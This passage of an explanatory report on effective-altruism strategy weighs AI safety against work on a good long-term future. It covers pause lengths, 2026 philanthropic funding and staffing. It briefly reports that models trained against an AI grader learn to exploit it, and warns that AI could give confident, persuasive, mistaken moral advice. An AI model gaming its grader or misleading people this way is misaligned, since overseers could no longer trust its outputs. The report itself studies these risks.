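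OscarD thought the first missions to other galaxies could lock in the values of whoever sent them. Hutchinson replied that later probes might overtake the early ones. She is right if the first probes are slow. A probe travelling at 10% of the speed of light takes 100 years to reach a star ten light years away, so one travelling at 99% could leave almost 90 years later and still arrive first. But if the first probe travels at 99%, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats as feasible, any rival has to leave within about five weeks to arrive first. For a galaxy a million light years away, a faster rival would have about 10,000 years. On those assumptions, early launches could settle who gets the nearby stars long before they settle who gets the distant galaxies.

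The claim that only extinction has lasting effects also weakens the long-term case for AI safety, which mostly affects who or what guides the future, not whether there is one. Someone who thinks we can't tell which civilisations will be better in the long run has no long-term reason to prefer a human one to an AI one. MacAskill sees no strong reason why people could judge whether a human or an AI civilisation would be better, but not whether American or Chinese dominance would be.

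A critic can answer that a civilisation run by valueless AI is an easier case to judge. That is a fair reason to prioritise preventing AI takeover, but a critic who gives it can no longer claim that only extinction has predictable long-term effects. Even extinction may matter less than it seems, because another species or aliens might eventually replace us. If their civilisations would be as good as ours, MacAskill thinks preventing human extinction could be worth about 75% less than we would otherwise think.

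### Wei Dai, MacAskill and the length of a pause

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy, agrees that alignment is not the only problem. But in October 2025 he argued in the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that people will probably fail to solve at least one of the other problems without a long pause in AI development, perhaps several decades. For example, treating AIs well may depend on understanding consciousness, and the economics of a world with AGI may favour concentrated power whatever anyone does. Protecting people from AI persuasion may require progress in "metaphilosophy", the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, which Dai thinks could take decades.

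He worried that a movement devoted to these problems would make a pause harder to achieve. People tend to be overconfident about their own ideas, and members' jobs, status and identities would depend on solutions they believed were good. They might then resist the conclusion that nobody can solve the problems in time.

Dai was also wary of making effective altruism the centre of this work, because he sees unusually strong altruism as a sign of philosophical overconfidence. MacAskill replied that he didn't want it to be the only centre, but that almost nobody else was doing the work. He compared this with the early days of AI alignment, when nearly all the researchers came from effective altruism and the related rationalist community. The comparison supports starting the work, but it doesn't address Dai's worry about overconfidence.

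MacAskill's main objection was that Dai was asking whether people could solve the problems, when he should have asked how much good they could expect to do. MacAskill also wants to slow AI down, and in particular to pause when it reaches human level. But he thinks the value of extra time rises at most with its logarithm, which means that each doubling adds the same amount:

log(12 months) − log(6 months) = log(20 years) − log(10 years) = log 2

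On this assumption, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to 20, and should be far easier to achieve. MacAskill thinks the first increase is probably worth more. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and there is nothing left to gain once they have solved a problem. He also thinks even a short delay would help people avoid being taken by surprise.

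He added that some progress doesn't need a delay. Developers could train AI to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, and governments could arrange for leaders to hear the results. Companies could also avoid making partisan AI advisers that reinforce what their users already believe.

#### Why a long pause might be worth more

Dai answered that his warning didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but gave three reasons to expect longer pauses to be worth more than MacAskill thought. One is that people may have to solve several problems to get a near-best future, and failing at any of them could lose most of its value. He offered a formula to illustrate this:

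f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of solving one problem with a pause of x years, f(x), is 50% with no pause, and each decade of pause halves the remaining chance of failure. If people must solve four independent problems, the chance of success is f(x)⁴.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 6 months | 51.7% | 7.1% |
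| 1 year | 53.3% | 8.1% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 12.5. With four problems, the first decade adds about 25 points and the second about 27. In the four-problem case, going from 10 years to 20 adds about 28 times as much as going from six months to a year, whereas the two gains are equal under MacAskill's logarithm.

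MacAskill can't easily reject the idea that failures compound, because he and Moorhouse rely on it when they argue that the best futures are a narrow target. But they also expect success on different challenges to be correlated, since a society that reasons well is likely to handle many of them well. If they are right, the chance of solving all four is higher than Dai's formula implies, and the early years of a pause could matter more.

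The formula also assumes that progress is slow. Even with only one problem, lengthening a pause from ten years to 20 years adds nearly eight times as much as lengthening it from six months to a year. If human-level AI made this research 20 times as fast, six extra months would achieve as much as ten years at the old speed, and a short pause might be enough. The disagreement about how long a pause should be is therefore largely about whether AI can do trustworthy philosophy.

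Dai's other reasons were that a long pause might allow people to enhance human intelligence, with each new generation working faster than the last, and that progress might have a threshold, where humanity becomes just wise enough to see that it should keep AI paused until the risks are acceptable. The last bit of effort to reach that threshold would be enormously valuable. But the threshold could also support a short pause, if humanity is already close to it.

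#### Can people trust AI's advice?

Dai thought that asking AI to solve these problems could backfire badly. Like Dickens, he saw no reliable test of good philosophy, and he thought it might be easier for an AI to produce arguments that people like than arguments that are right. He said researchers already see something similar when they use one language model to grade another in training, because the model being trained learns to exploit the grader. MacAskill had wanted leaders to listen to AI's results, and Dai asked what would happen if they couldn't or shouldn't trust those results.

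A later commenter asked what Dai would do if there were no pause and he had $1 billion to spend on AI labour at the critical time. Dai said good strategic advice might matter even more than good philosophy, because humans are terrible at strategy. He would ask a competent AI what questions to ask and how to spend the money. But he thought leaders might not ask such questions or believe the answers, and that different AIs could give different people different answers.

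Leaving hard questions to AI is risky even if safety researchers solve alignment first, because an AI that never tries to take over could still give confident, persuasive and mistaken moral advice. People therefore need to develop a way to check that advice before they rely on it for decisions they can't reverse.

#### Starting with a month

MacAskill (2025) developed his case for short pauses in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, which he posted three days after his original post. He imagines that the leading country pauses frontier AI development for one month, after which its leaders may decide that they need another month, and then several more. They would make each decision with more information and better AI advice than anyone has today, and the pause could become very long without anyone agreeing to that at the start. He suggests the same approach for a global constitutional convention,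 which could begin with a month of talks and agree on a temporary constitution for a year.

OscarD liked the idea but thought that openly presenting a short pause as the start of a long one could make it harder to win political support, because people who want rapid AI progress would see the first month as a slippery slope. He didn't think this was a reason to hide the plan.

Jacob Watts doubted the comparison with rulers who extend their own power. He argued that those rulers want the same thing throughout, whereas a pause keeps growing only if leaders become more convinced of the value of reflection. He also warned that a series of longer and longer temporary constitutions could itself become a gradual form of lock-in.

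Someone who shares Dai's view could still support a one-month pause as a step towards the decades he thinks may be necessary. The risk is that leaders spend the month congratulating themselves and then carry on, with AI advisers telling them they have thought about it enough.

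## How much money goes to each, and does the growth of safety funding change the answer?

The critics' fifth premise is that people and money are scarce, so whatever goes to flourishing would otherwise go to safety. In 2026, money for safety became much less scarce. Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects, keeps a list of the main philanthropic funders. The November edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these figures:

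| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | About $32 million | About $138 million |
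| Sum | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Longview advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from the investor Jaan Tallinn.

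On these figures, safety funding more than tripled in a year, but Manifund warns that many of them are best guesses. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own. Manifund extrapolated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from about $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June. By November, the foundation had still not published a list of those grants. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

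Several totals also cover more than AI safety. Macroscopic's total includes animal welfare, and the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. The 2025 figure for Coefficient includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

Coefficient's own narrower count shows equally fast growth. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. She expected it to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. But some of these commitments will pay for several years of work, such as a $68 million, three-year grant to the research group Epoch AI.

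Not every funder grew. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed individuals and new projects, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million and is trying to raise more. Someone who wants $50,000 to test an idea may therefore not have benefited from the growth in the field's funding.

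### How much more is coming?

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, so the shares pledged to philanthropy now have a market price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate pledges. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, and the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion, both valued at $95 a share. The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price.

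OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). He made the decision public in September, and the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It has also lowered the valuation it wants from private investors, from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

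Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the two companies could together produce "$40-ish billion" of new American philanthropy a year. The figure comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, and assumes that donors will hold about $400 billion for charity and spend 10% of it every year. Giving $40 billion a year would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all American giving.

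Both assumptions could be badly wrong. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records a July event where Berger said the total depends on the share prices of two volatile companies. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, added that in earlier waves of new wealth, even rich people who talked about giving gave only 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $400 billion would produce $4–6 billion a year. Reich worries most about donor-advised funds, accounts where donors get their full tax benefit at once and never have to pass the money on. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich answered that even with that average, many accounts can pay out nothing for decades.

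Reich also gave a reason to expect more. People who think AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their charitable money for later, so Anthropic's new millionaires should give quickly if they believe what their employer says about AI.

Very little of this money has a stated connection to safety. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company and gives AI's effect on jobs as one possible use for the new fund, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The fund has no timetable for payouts. In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell all their shares.

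The gifts Anthropic has already announced support the same conclusion. Canelakes lists $200 million for research and action on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, $50 million for charities around San Francisco, and $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last is close to AI safety, and it is about 9% of the total.

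The OpenAI Foundation held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its giving has sped up since. The foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item about a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. That is still only 0.6% of its holdings, and the foundation spreads it over curing diseases, civil society and AI resilience.

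If donors spent $40 billion a year and 5% of it went to safety, safety would gain $2 billion a year, more than the total of Manifund's list for 2026. If they spent 1% of their assets, the same 5% share would be $200 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what safety will receive. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities for the global poor and for wild animals preparing to compete for the same donors. According to DT Next's *Charitable wealth*, Ransohoff also expects interest in "flourishing, meaning and what makes a life good", so the new money could pay for more work on the quality of the future too.

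Some safety groups may not want money from Anthropic shares. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and an organisation that wants to regulate Anthropic has an obvious reason to be careful about depending on such money.

### What does flourishing-focused work receive?

This side is much harder to count, because a lot of the money sits inside budgets labelled AI safety. Several of the funders on Manifund's list pay for both:

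- Macroscopic's AI work covers misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and AI welfare. Preventing misuse is mostly safety and AI welfare is mostly flourishing, but Manifund gives no breakdown.
- The Transformative AI Fund supports technical safety and "post-AGI governance", meaning how to run a world that already has AGI. By November it had not made any of its grants public.
- The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German fund that Manifund expects to give about $10 million this year, includes concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on human development among its topics.
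- Longview has a private fund for digital minds, for which it publishes no figure.

Manifund expects Macroscopic, GTR and the Transformative AI Fund (with its predecessor) to give $114 million this year. If we counted all of it as money for flourishing, it would be about 6% of the list. That is too high for those three, since much of their money plainly goes to safety, but it leaves out Longview's fund and anything the larger funders spend on the same questions. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient mentions that his team wants to develop a strategy for AI character, which is also one of MacAskill's main interests. So even the world's largest safety budget probably includes some flourishing-focused work.

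The Survival and Flourishing Fund has both aims in its name. Most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, but about half the money in its main 2026 round, $31 million, went through a "Freedom Track". We can't tell from the label which aim that money served.

Other grants that sound like work on flourishing are mostly not about the long-run future. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient call for proposals, worth $10–30 million, on health and wellbeing in an age of transformative AI. The call mainly concerns people in poorer countries over the coming years. A good grant from it could save many lives without affecting long-run questions such as who owns the resources of space.

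Commenting on Hutchinson's post in May 2026, MacAskill guessed that people in effective altruism and AI safety put "1-2 OOMs more" money and labour into AI safety than into one part of the newer work, preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. That means 10 to 100 times as much. Applied to this year's $1.85 billion for safety, the ratio would imply between $18.5 million and $185 million for work on concentration of power. These figures are rough, because his ratio was a guess that adjusted for quality and included labour as well as money.

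MacAskill thinks the ratio is "out of whack", and he has a little evidence that others agree. At a meeting on existential security in February, he asked people where they would send one highly capable person. They ranked concentration of power first and misaligned AI second. Post-AGI governance tied for third, AI wellbeing and rights came seventh, and space governance came last of nine. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that the respondents were probably not typical.

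If flourishing-focused work takes something important from AI safety, it is probably not money. If the three mixed funders closed all their other programmes and gave the whole $114 million to safety, the total for everything else on Manifund's list would grow by less than 7%. Safety funding grew by about that much every month in 2026.

### Is the next dollar worth less than it was?

Cotton-Barratt assumed that safety work has logarithmic returns, which means an extra dollar does a third as much good when the field is three times as large. Defenders of flourishing-focused work could therefore argue that the growth in safety funding in 2026 cut its marginal value by about two thirds. But the assumption treats the problem and the stock of projects as fixed, and both have changed.

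Suppose a funder ranks 20 safety projects from best to worst, each costing $10 million. With $50 million it funds the best five, so an extra grant would go to the sixth. If its budget grows to $160 million, it funds 16, and an extra grant would go to the seventeenth, which may be poor. But if people have meanwhile come up with 40 more projects with a similar range of quality, the seventeenth out of 60 is about as good as the sixth out of 20 was, so an extra grant is worth about as much as before.

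In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient argued that the supply of good projects had grown for three reasons: better AI gives safety researchers better tools, more qualified people want to do the research, and politicians are more willing to listen. Its main comparison was with climate change, which received $9–15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, about 20 times Coefficient's estimate for AI safety in 2024. With this year's total for safety and the same climate figure, the ratio is between five and eight. Either ratio shows that philanthropists neglect AI safety relative to climate change, but not that another billion dollars would reduce the risk by much.

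Coefficient Giving said it could usually find outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants it makes with Moskovitz and Tuna's money. One reason is that the couple prefer not to make some grants, such as those to certain conservative policy groups. Some organisations also want most of their income to come from other funders, so a dollar from a new donor lets them accept roughly another dollar from Coefficient. A European policy group is also more persuasive in Europe if it has European funders.

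Coefficient advises donors and is looking for more of them, so it isn't a neutral judge. But if it is right, safety can need more money from new donors even while its largest funder already funds much weaker projects. A critic's case for funding safety instead of digital minds is then stronger when made to a small donor than to Moskovitz.

There is also direct evidence that good projects go unfunded. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed by Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications in its first round. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. At the round's average of about $30,000 each, funding all 58 would have cost less than $2 million, or 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. The field as a whole clearly had the money, so if the reviewers were right about those projects, it lacked a way to get the money to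 them.

Larger organisations have absorbed money quickly. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient to cover two years. It says it doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. It is too early to know how much the new staff and grants will reduce risk.

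### When people are the limit

Muehlhauser thinks the scarcest thing in AI safety is people who can decide where the money should go. In May he wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people could find and evaluate projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, he said, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

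A commenter called Scott, who sometimes helps allocate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, found this hard to believe. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. The fund hires people like him for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient can't do it too.

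Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups but listed reasons why an organisation can have a funding gap even if Coefficient thinks it is doing well:

- It wants money from someone other than Coefficient.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient's other options would.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't keep rechecking everyone.
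- It is waiting in the queue for someone to look at its application.

Only the second reason means safety is running short of good uses for money. The first means it lacks the right kind of donor, and the other two mean it lacks staff. Muehlhauser did not indicate how common each reason is, and that information would best show whether the marginal value of safety funding has fallen.

By September, Coefficient had shortened its investigations and cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The record total in August suggests these changes helped, but Oehlsen still named staff time as the main limit on Coefficient's impact. She also thought there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

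Founders may be even scarcer. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post by the head of Coefficient's AI governance team, says funders receive no promising applications for most of the things they would like to support. The gaps include software to stop people from stealing AI models, technology for checking whether countries comply with AI treaties, and policy work in neglected countries. Coefficient now often designs an organisation itself and then looks for someone to run it, which takes far more staff time than reading applications.

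Spending faster also has risks. A bad safety grant can help build what the donor feared, which is worse than wasting the money. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought that Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" with hindsight. This risk is a reason to hold back some money, even when timelines are short. But Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

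The shortage of staff makes it harder to say how much safety loses when a donor chooses flourishing. Suppose someone planned to give $1 million to a good safety group but gives it to research on digital minds instead. If Coefficient notices the gap and fills it, the safety group loses nothing, and the loss is whatever good Coefficient would otherwise have done with its last $1 million. On Coefficient's own figures, that is between a fifth and a half as much good as an outside donor's best option would have done. But if nobody at Coefficient has time to look, or the group can't take more money from Coefficient, safety loses the full value of the gift.

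### Is AI development growing faster than safety?

Safety funding could triple and still fall behind if the danger grew faster. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing, about 44 times what everyone on Manifund's list together expects to give to safety this year. That is one company's income from one share sale, and it will spend the money over several years, but Dickens's rough figure of 100 to 1 for investment in capabilities against alignment also suggests a large gap. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired employees away from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, for three or four times their pay. Part of any increase in safety funding therefore goes to keeping existing staff.

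These comparisons leave out the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves, which Manifund's list doesn't cover. They may also overstate how much money safety needs. If a model costs 100 times as much to develop, testing it for dangerous behaviour doesn't necessarily cost 100 times as much. Other safety costs do rise with development, such as monitoring millions of AI agents or renting enough computing power to experiment on large models.

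The speed of AI progress may matter more than the amount of funding. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. If safety researchers must solve the same problems in half the time, they need about twice the effort each year, so tripling their funding leaves them only about 1.6 times better off. Even that assumes money can buy effort at the old price, which is doubtful when staff are scarce and some research has to be done in sequence.

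The growth in safety funding is a fair reply to critics who object to a foundation spending $5 million on digital minds. Losing that $5 million is unlikely to hold back safety work much, unless it would have gone to a group that Coefficient can't or won't support. But the growth makes losing staff to other work a bigger concern, because people who can use money well are more valuable when there is more of it. If someone who could have directed $30 million a year in grants at Coefficient runs the $5 million programme instead, and Coefficient can't replace them, the $30 million may go unspent for another year.

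## Would the people who do flourishing work otherwise work on safety?

Displacement is the safety work lost because a person or a dollar went to flourishing-focused work instead. For people, it is the product of three numbers:

safety work lost = N × s × p

Safety loses the equivalent of N × s × p full-time workers, where N is the number of people who take up flourishing-focused work, s is the share of them who would otherwise have worked on safety, and p is how productive they would have been there, relative to a typical safety worker. Suppose 100 people take it up, 30% of them would have gone into safety, and those 30 would have been half as productive as is typical. Safety then loses the equivalent of 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 full-time workers. Someone who counts all 100 as a loss to safety assumes that s and p are both 1.

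### How large is the safety field?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimated in September 2025 that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. Losing 15 of them would shrink the workforce by 1.4%. The technical side was growing by about 21% a year and the rest by about 30%, so the field would replace them in roughly three weeks. If it kept growing at those rates, it has about 1,450 people now.

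McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. Ben, a commenter, objected that this misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't use the label, especially in universities. His centre had about 18 technical safety staff, but McAleese had listed ten. Sean, who works at a Cambridge centre listed as having 25 staff, thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

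Other estimates are even rougher. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested in March that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. A month later, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, 2026) put the number of researchers alone at a few thousand. Fifteen workers are 5% of a field of 300 and 0.5% of a field of 3,000.

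Far fewer people do flourishing-focused work. In October 2025 a Forethought researcher, writing to recruit colleagues, guessed that about 50 people worldwide were giving significant attention to the kind of questions Forethought studies. The researcher warned that the guess could easily have missed people, because the area cuts across disciplines and has no shared vocabulary. Forethought had nine staff then, and its *About us* page listed 14 in November 2026.

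If all 50 would otherwise have been typical safety workers, safety has lost the equivalent of 4.5% of McAleese's total. The present loss can be much larger only if the 50 are far more productive than most people in safety, or if the guess missed a lot of people. The objection is stronger against MacAskill's hope that 15% of effective altruists, and later 30% or more, will work mainly outside the classic causes.

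McAleese also counts Forethought as a safety organisation, with eight staff. His total therefore stays the same when someone moves to Forethought from another organisation on his list, though a critic would count that person as lost to safety work.

### Different skills

Defenders have good reason to think that s and p are often low. A philosopher who studies what counts as death for a digital mind may be unable to train a language model, and a space lawyer may have nothing to contribute to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. If the philosopher would be a tenth as productive as a typical safety researcher, moving ten such philosophers into safety would add the equivalent of one typical researcher, and philosophy would lose the work of all ten.

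Technical safety also attracts people through pay, status and fellowships. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill says that a technical safety researcher at some employers can start on about $1 million a year, including equity, in a high-status job. Public campaigning, he says, pays much less and attracts a lot more hate. Topaz and colleagues counted more than 20 research fellowships in AI safety and expected them to train 2,000–2,500 people in 2026. So many people are already applying to do safety research that there is no need to persuade philosophers to retrain for it.

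Those applicants also reduce the loss to safety when a researcher takes a job in another field. Many organisations told Topaz and colleagues that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified people. If someone turns down a safety job for a flourishing one and the next candidate is 90% as good, safety loses a tenth of the first candidate's work, provided the next candidate would not have done safety work anyway. The formula leaves this out, so it overstates the loss wherever good replacements are available.

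But high pay is also evidence that good people are hard to find. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still can't hire enough of them, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that it could raise the money to grow to many times its 35 staff, but that a shortage of people was holding it back. Most likely, the fellowships produce many beginners but few people who are ready for METR. Topaz and colleagues also thought that extra researchers were adding less than before, especially outside the top 10%. Safety therefore still suffers a serious loss when a strong technical researcher moves to flourishing-focused work, but a much smaller one when an average researcher does.

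### Where Forethought's staff came from

Forethought's *Careers* page gives its staff's backgrounds as computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics. That sounds like a different pool of people from the one that safety draws on, but their previous jobs suggest a large overlap:

- Tom Davidson was a research scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute.
- Mia Taylor spent three years at the Center on Long-Term Risk, latterly as its interim research director.
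- Stefan Torges oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants at Macroscopic, and earlier launched a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk.
- Hazel Browne was a researcher and grantmaker at Coefficient Giving.
- Linch Zhang, once a software engineer at Google, was a researcher at Rethink Priorities and a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund.
- John Bridge was a constitutional lawyer for the British government, then a fellow in risk management at the Centre for the Governance of AI.
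- Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that follows what AI companies do about safety.

These seven are half of Forethought's staff, and each had worked for at least one organisation that McAleese counts as part of the safety field. Two of Forethought's visiting scholars have similar histories. Tamera Lanham worked on Anthropic's alignment team, where she studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Matt Putz co-founded ARENA, which trains people in machine learning for safety work, and later worked at the European Commission's AI Office.

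The two fields' training also overlaps. MATS, one of the main safety fellowships, has a Forethought stream that covers subjects including AI welfare and governance, with Davidson as a mentor. A fellow who joins the stream might otherwise have worked with a safety researcher, or might not have applied to MATS.

So s is probably well above the example's 30% for Forethought. But a person's last job doesn't show what they would be doing now. People leave fields because they are tired of the work, were never well suited to it, or lost their job when their employer closed, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in August. Forethought's founders also knew the safety field well already, whereas a law professor who starts writing about AI rights is much less likely to have come from it.

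### Safety is short of generalists

The argument that flourishing work doesn't draw people away from safety because it needs different skills is weakest for people whose skills are useful almost anywhere. Topaz and colleagues argue that safety's worst shortage is of "generalists", meaning programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff, founders and others who make research happen or put it to use. They had run talent programmes for two years and talked to about 30 senior leaders in the field over six months.

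| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | More than 20 | About 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | About 300 |
| Suitable applicants for a typical vacancy | Dozens | Often 0–5 |
| People already doing the work | A few thousand | A few hundred |

A non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications, but few applicants are generally competent, committed to the mission and knowledgeable enough about AI safety. Topaz and colleagues accept that an experienced accountant or lawyer can do much of an organisation's finance or legal work without that knowledge, but they think someone running a fellowship needs it to recognise which people and projects are promising. They estimated that the existing programmes led to only five to ten people a year being hired as generalists to build the field.

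The applicant figures are anecdotes from organisations in the authors' network. The post also announced a new programme for generalists, the Generator Residency, so the authors had a reason to stress the shortage. They claimed that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but declined to say that a generalist does more good.

That is still the best argument that displacement matters. If a flourishing group hires a researcher from a safety organisation and the replacement is 90% as good, safety loses 0.1 of a worker. If it hires a programme manager and the job stays empty for a year, safety loses a whole worker for that year, ten times as much.

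Forethought needs generalists as well. Five of its 14 staff work outside research, including a chief of staff and a director of operations, and it advertised for another operations person in the summer of 2026. Torges, Browne, Zhang and Putz had all worked as grantmakers, the role Muehlhauser considers the scarcest in safety. It would be wrong to count all four as full losses to safety, because Zhang managed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Forethought.

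Demand for people who understand both AI and institutions is still growing. Some American lawmakers want independent organisations to audit AI companies, and one proposal in Massachusetts would give the auditors access to models before release. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many realise. A lawyer with experience of AI risk management could help an auditor or a group working to prevent AI-assisted coups.

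The shortage may ease if training expands. The Generator Residency planned to take 15–30 people for three months. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two programmes that had come out of it by November, one for senior security professionals and one for technical people moving into policy. Neither existed when Topaz and colleagues described the gap in April.

### Are people from effective altruism worth more to safety?

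An argument in MacAskill's own post makes displacement look worse. He reports that others have argued to him that people from effective altruism tend to be "way more impactful" in AI safety than people from outside it. Most of the examples were too sensitive to publish, so he quoted the grantmaker Caleb Parikh, who listed well-known safety figures with ties to the movement, including Barnes, Hubinger, Shah and Greenblatt.

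MacAskill argues that the most valuable work often comes from understanding the whole problem and noticing something important that hardly anyone is doing. One example is AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. People who do this work may also make large personal sacrifices, as Kokotajlo did when he gave up much of his family's wealth to speak freely about OpenAI. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, told MacAskill that shared ideas make it easier for people in the field to work together.

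A list of successful people can't show how often effective altruists succeed, or how many outsiders would have done as well in the same jobs. But anyone who accepts the argument should set p above 1 for many of the people MacAskill hopes to recruit. The table shows how much this matters if 100 people take up flourishing-focused work, about twice the Forethought researcher's guess.

| Who the 100 people are | s | p | Safety workers lost | Share of 1,100 |
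|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly academic philosophers and lawyers | 10% | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| The mixture in the first example | 30% | 0.5 | 15 | 1.4% |
| Mostly former safety staff | 70% | 1 | 70 | 6% |
| Former safety staff of unusual ability | 70% | 2 | 140 | 13% |

These figures are illustrative, but the loss in the last row is almost 50 times the loss in the first. Who the 100 people are affects the loss much more than whether there are 80 or 120 of them.

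MacAskill could accept the last row and still want those people to move, because he thinks the newer areas benefit unusually from the same habits of mind. Suppose someone could do as much as two typical safety workers or six typical flourishing workers. If typical workers in the two fields do equal good, that person should choose flourishing, even though safety loses the equivalent of two typical workers. If a typical safety worker does four times as much good as a typical flourishing worker, the person should choose safety, by eight units to six. Displacement measures only what safety loses, so we also need to count the value of the work gained.

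In MacAskill's survey, from the comments on Hutchinson's post, 16 people ranked concentration of power first. The result is of limited help here because the question asked them to imagine someone who could work productively on anything. Real candidates are better at some things than others, and the few who could work productively on almost anything are the generalists whom safety organizations can't find.

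More money also makes each person more valuable. In a footnote, MacAskill sketches a standard economic model of how a movement turns money and labour into results:

results = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

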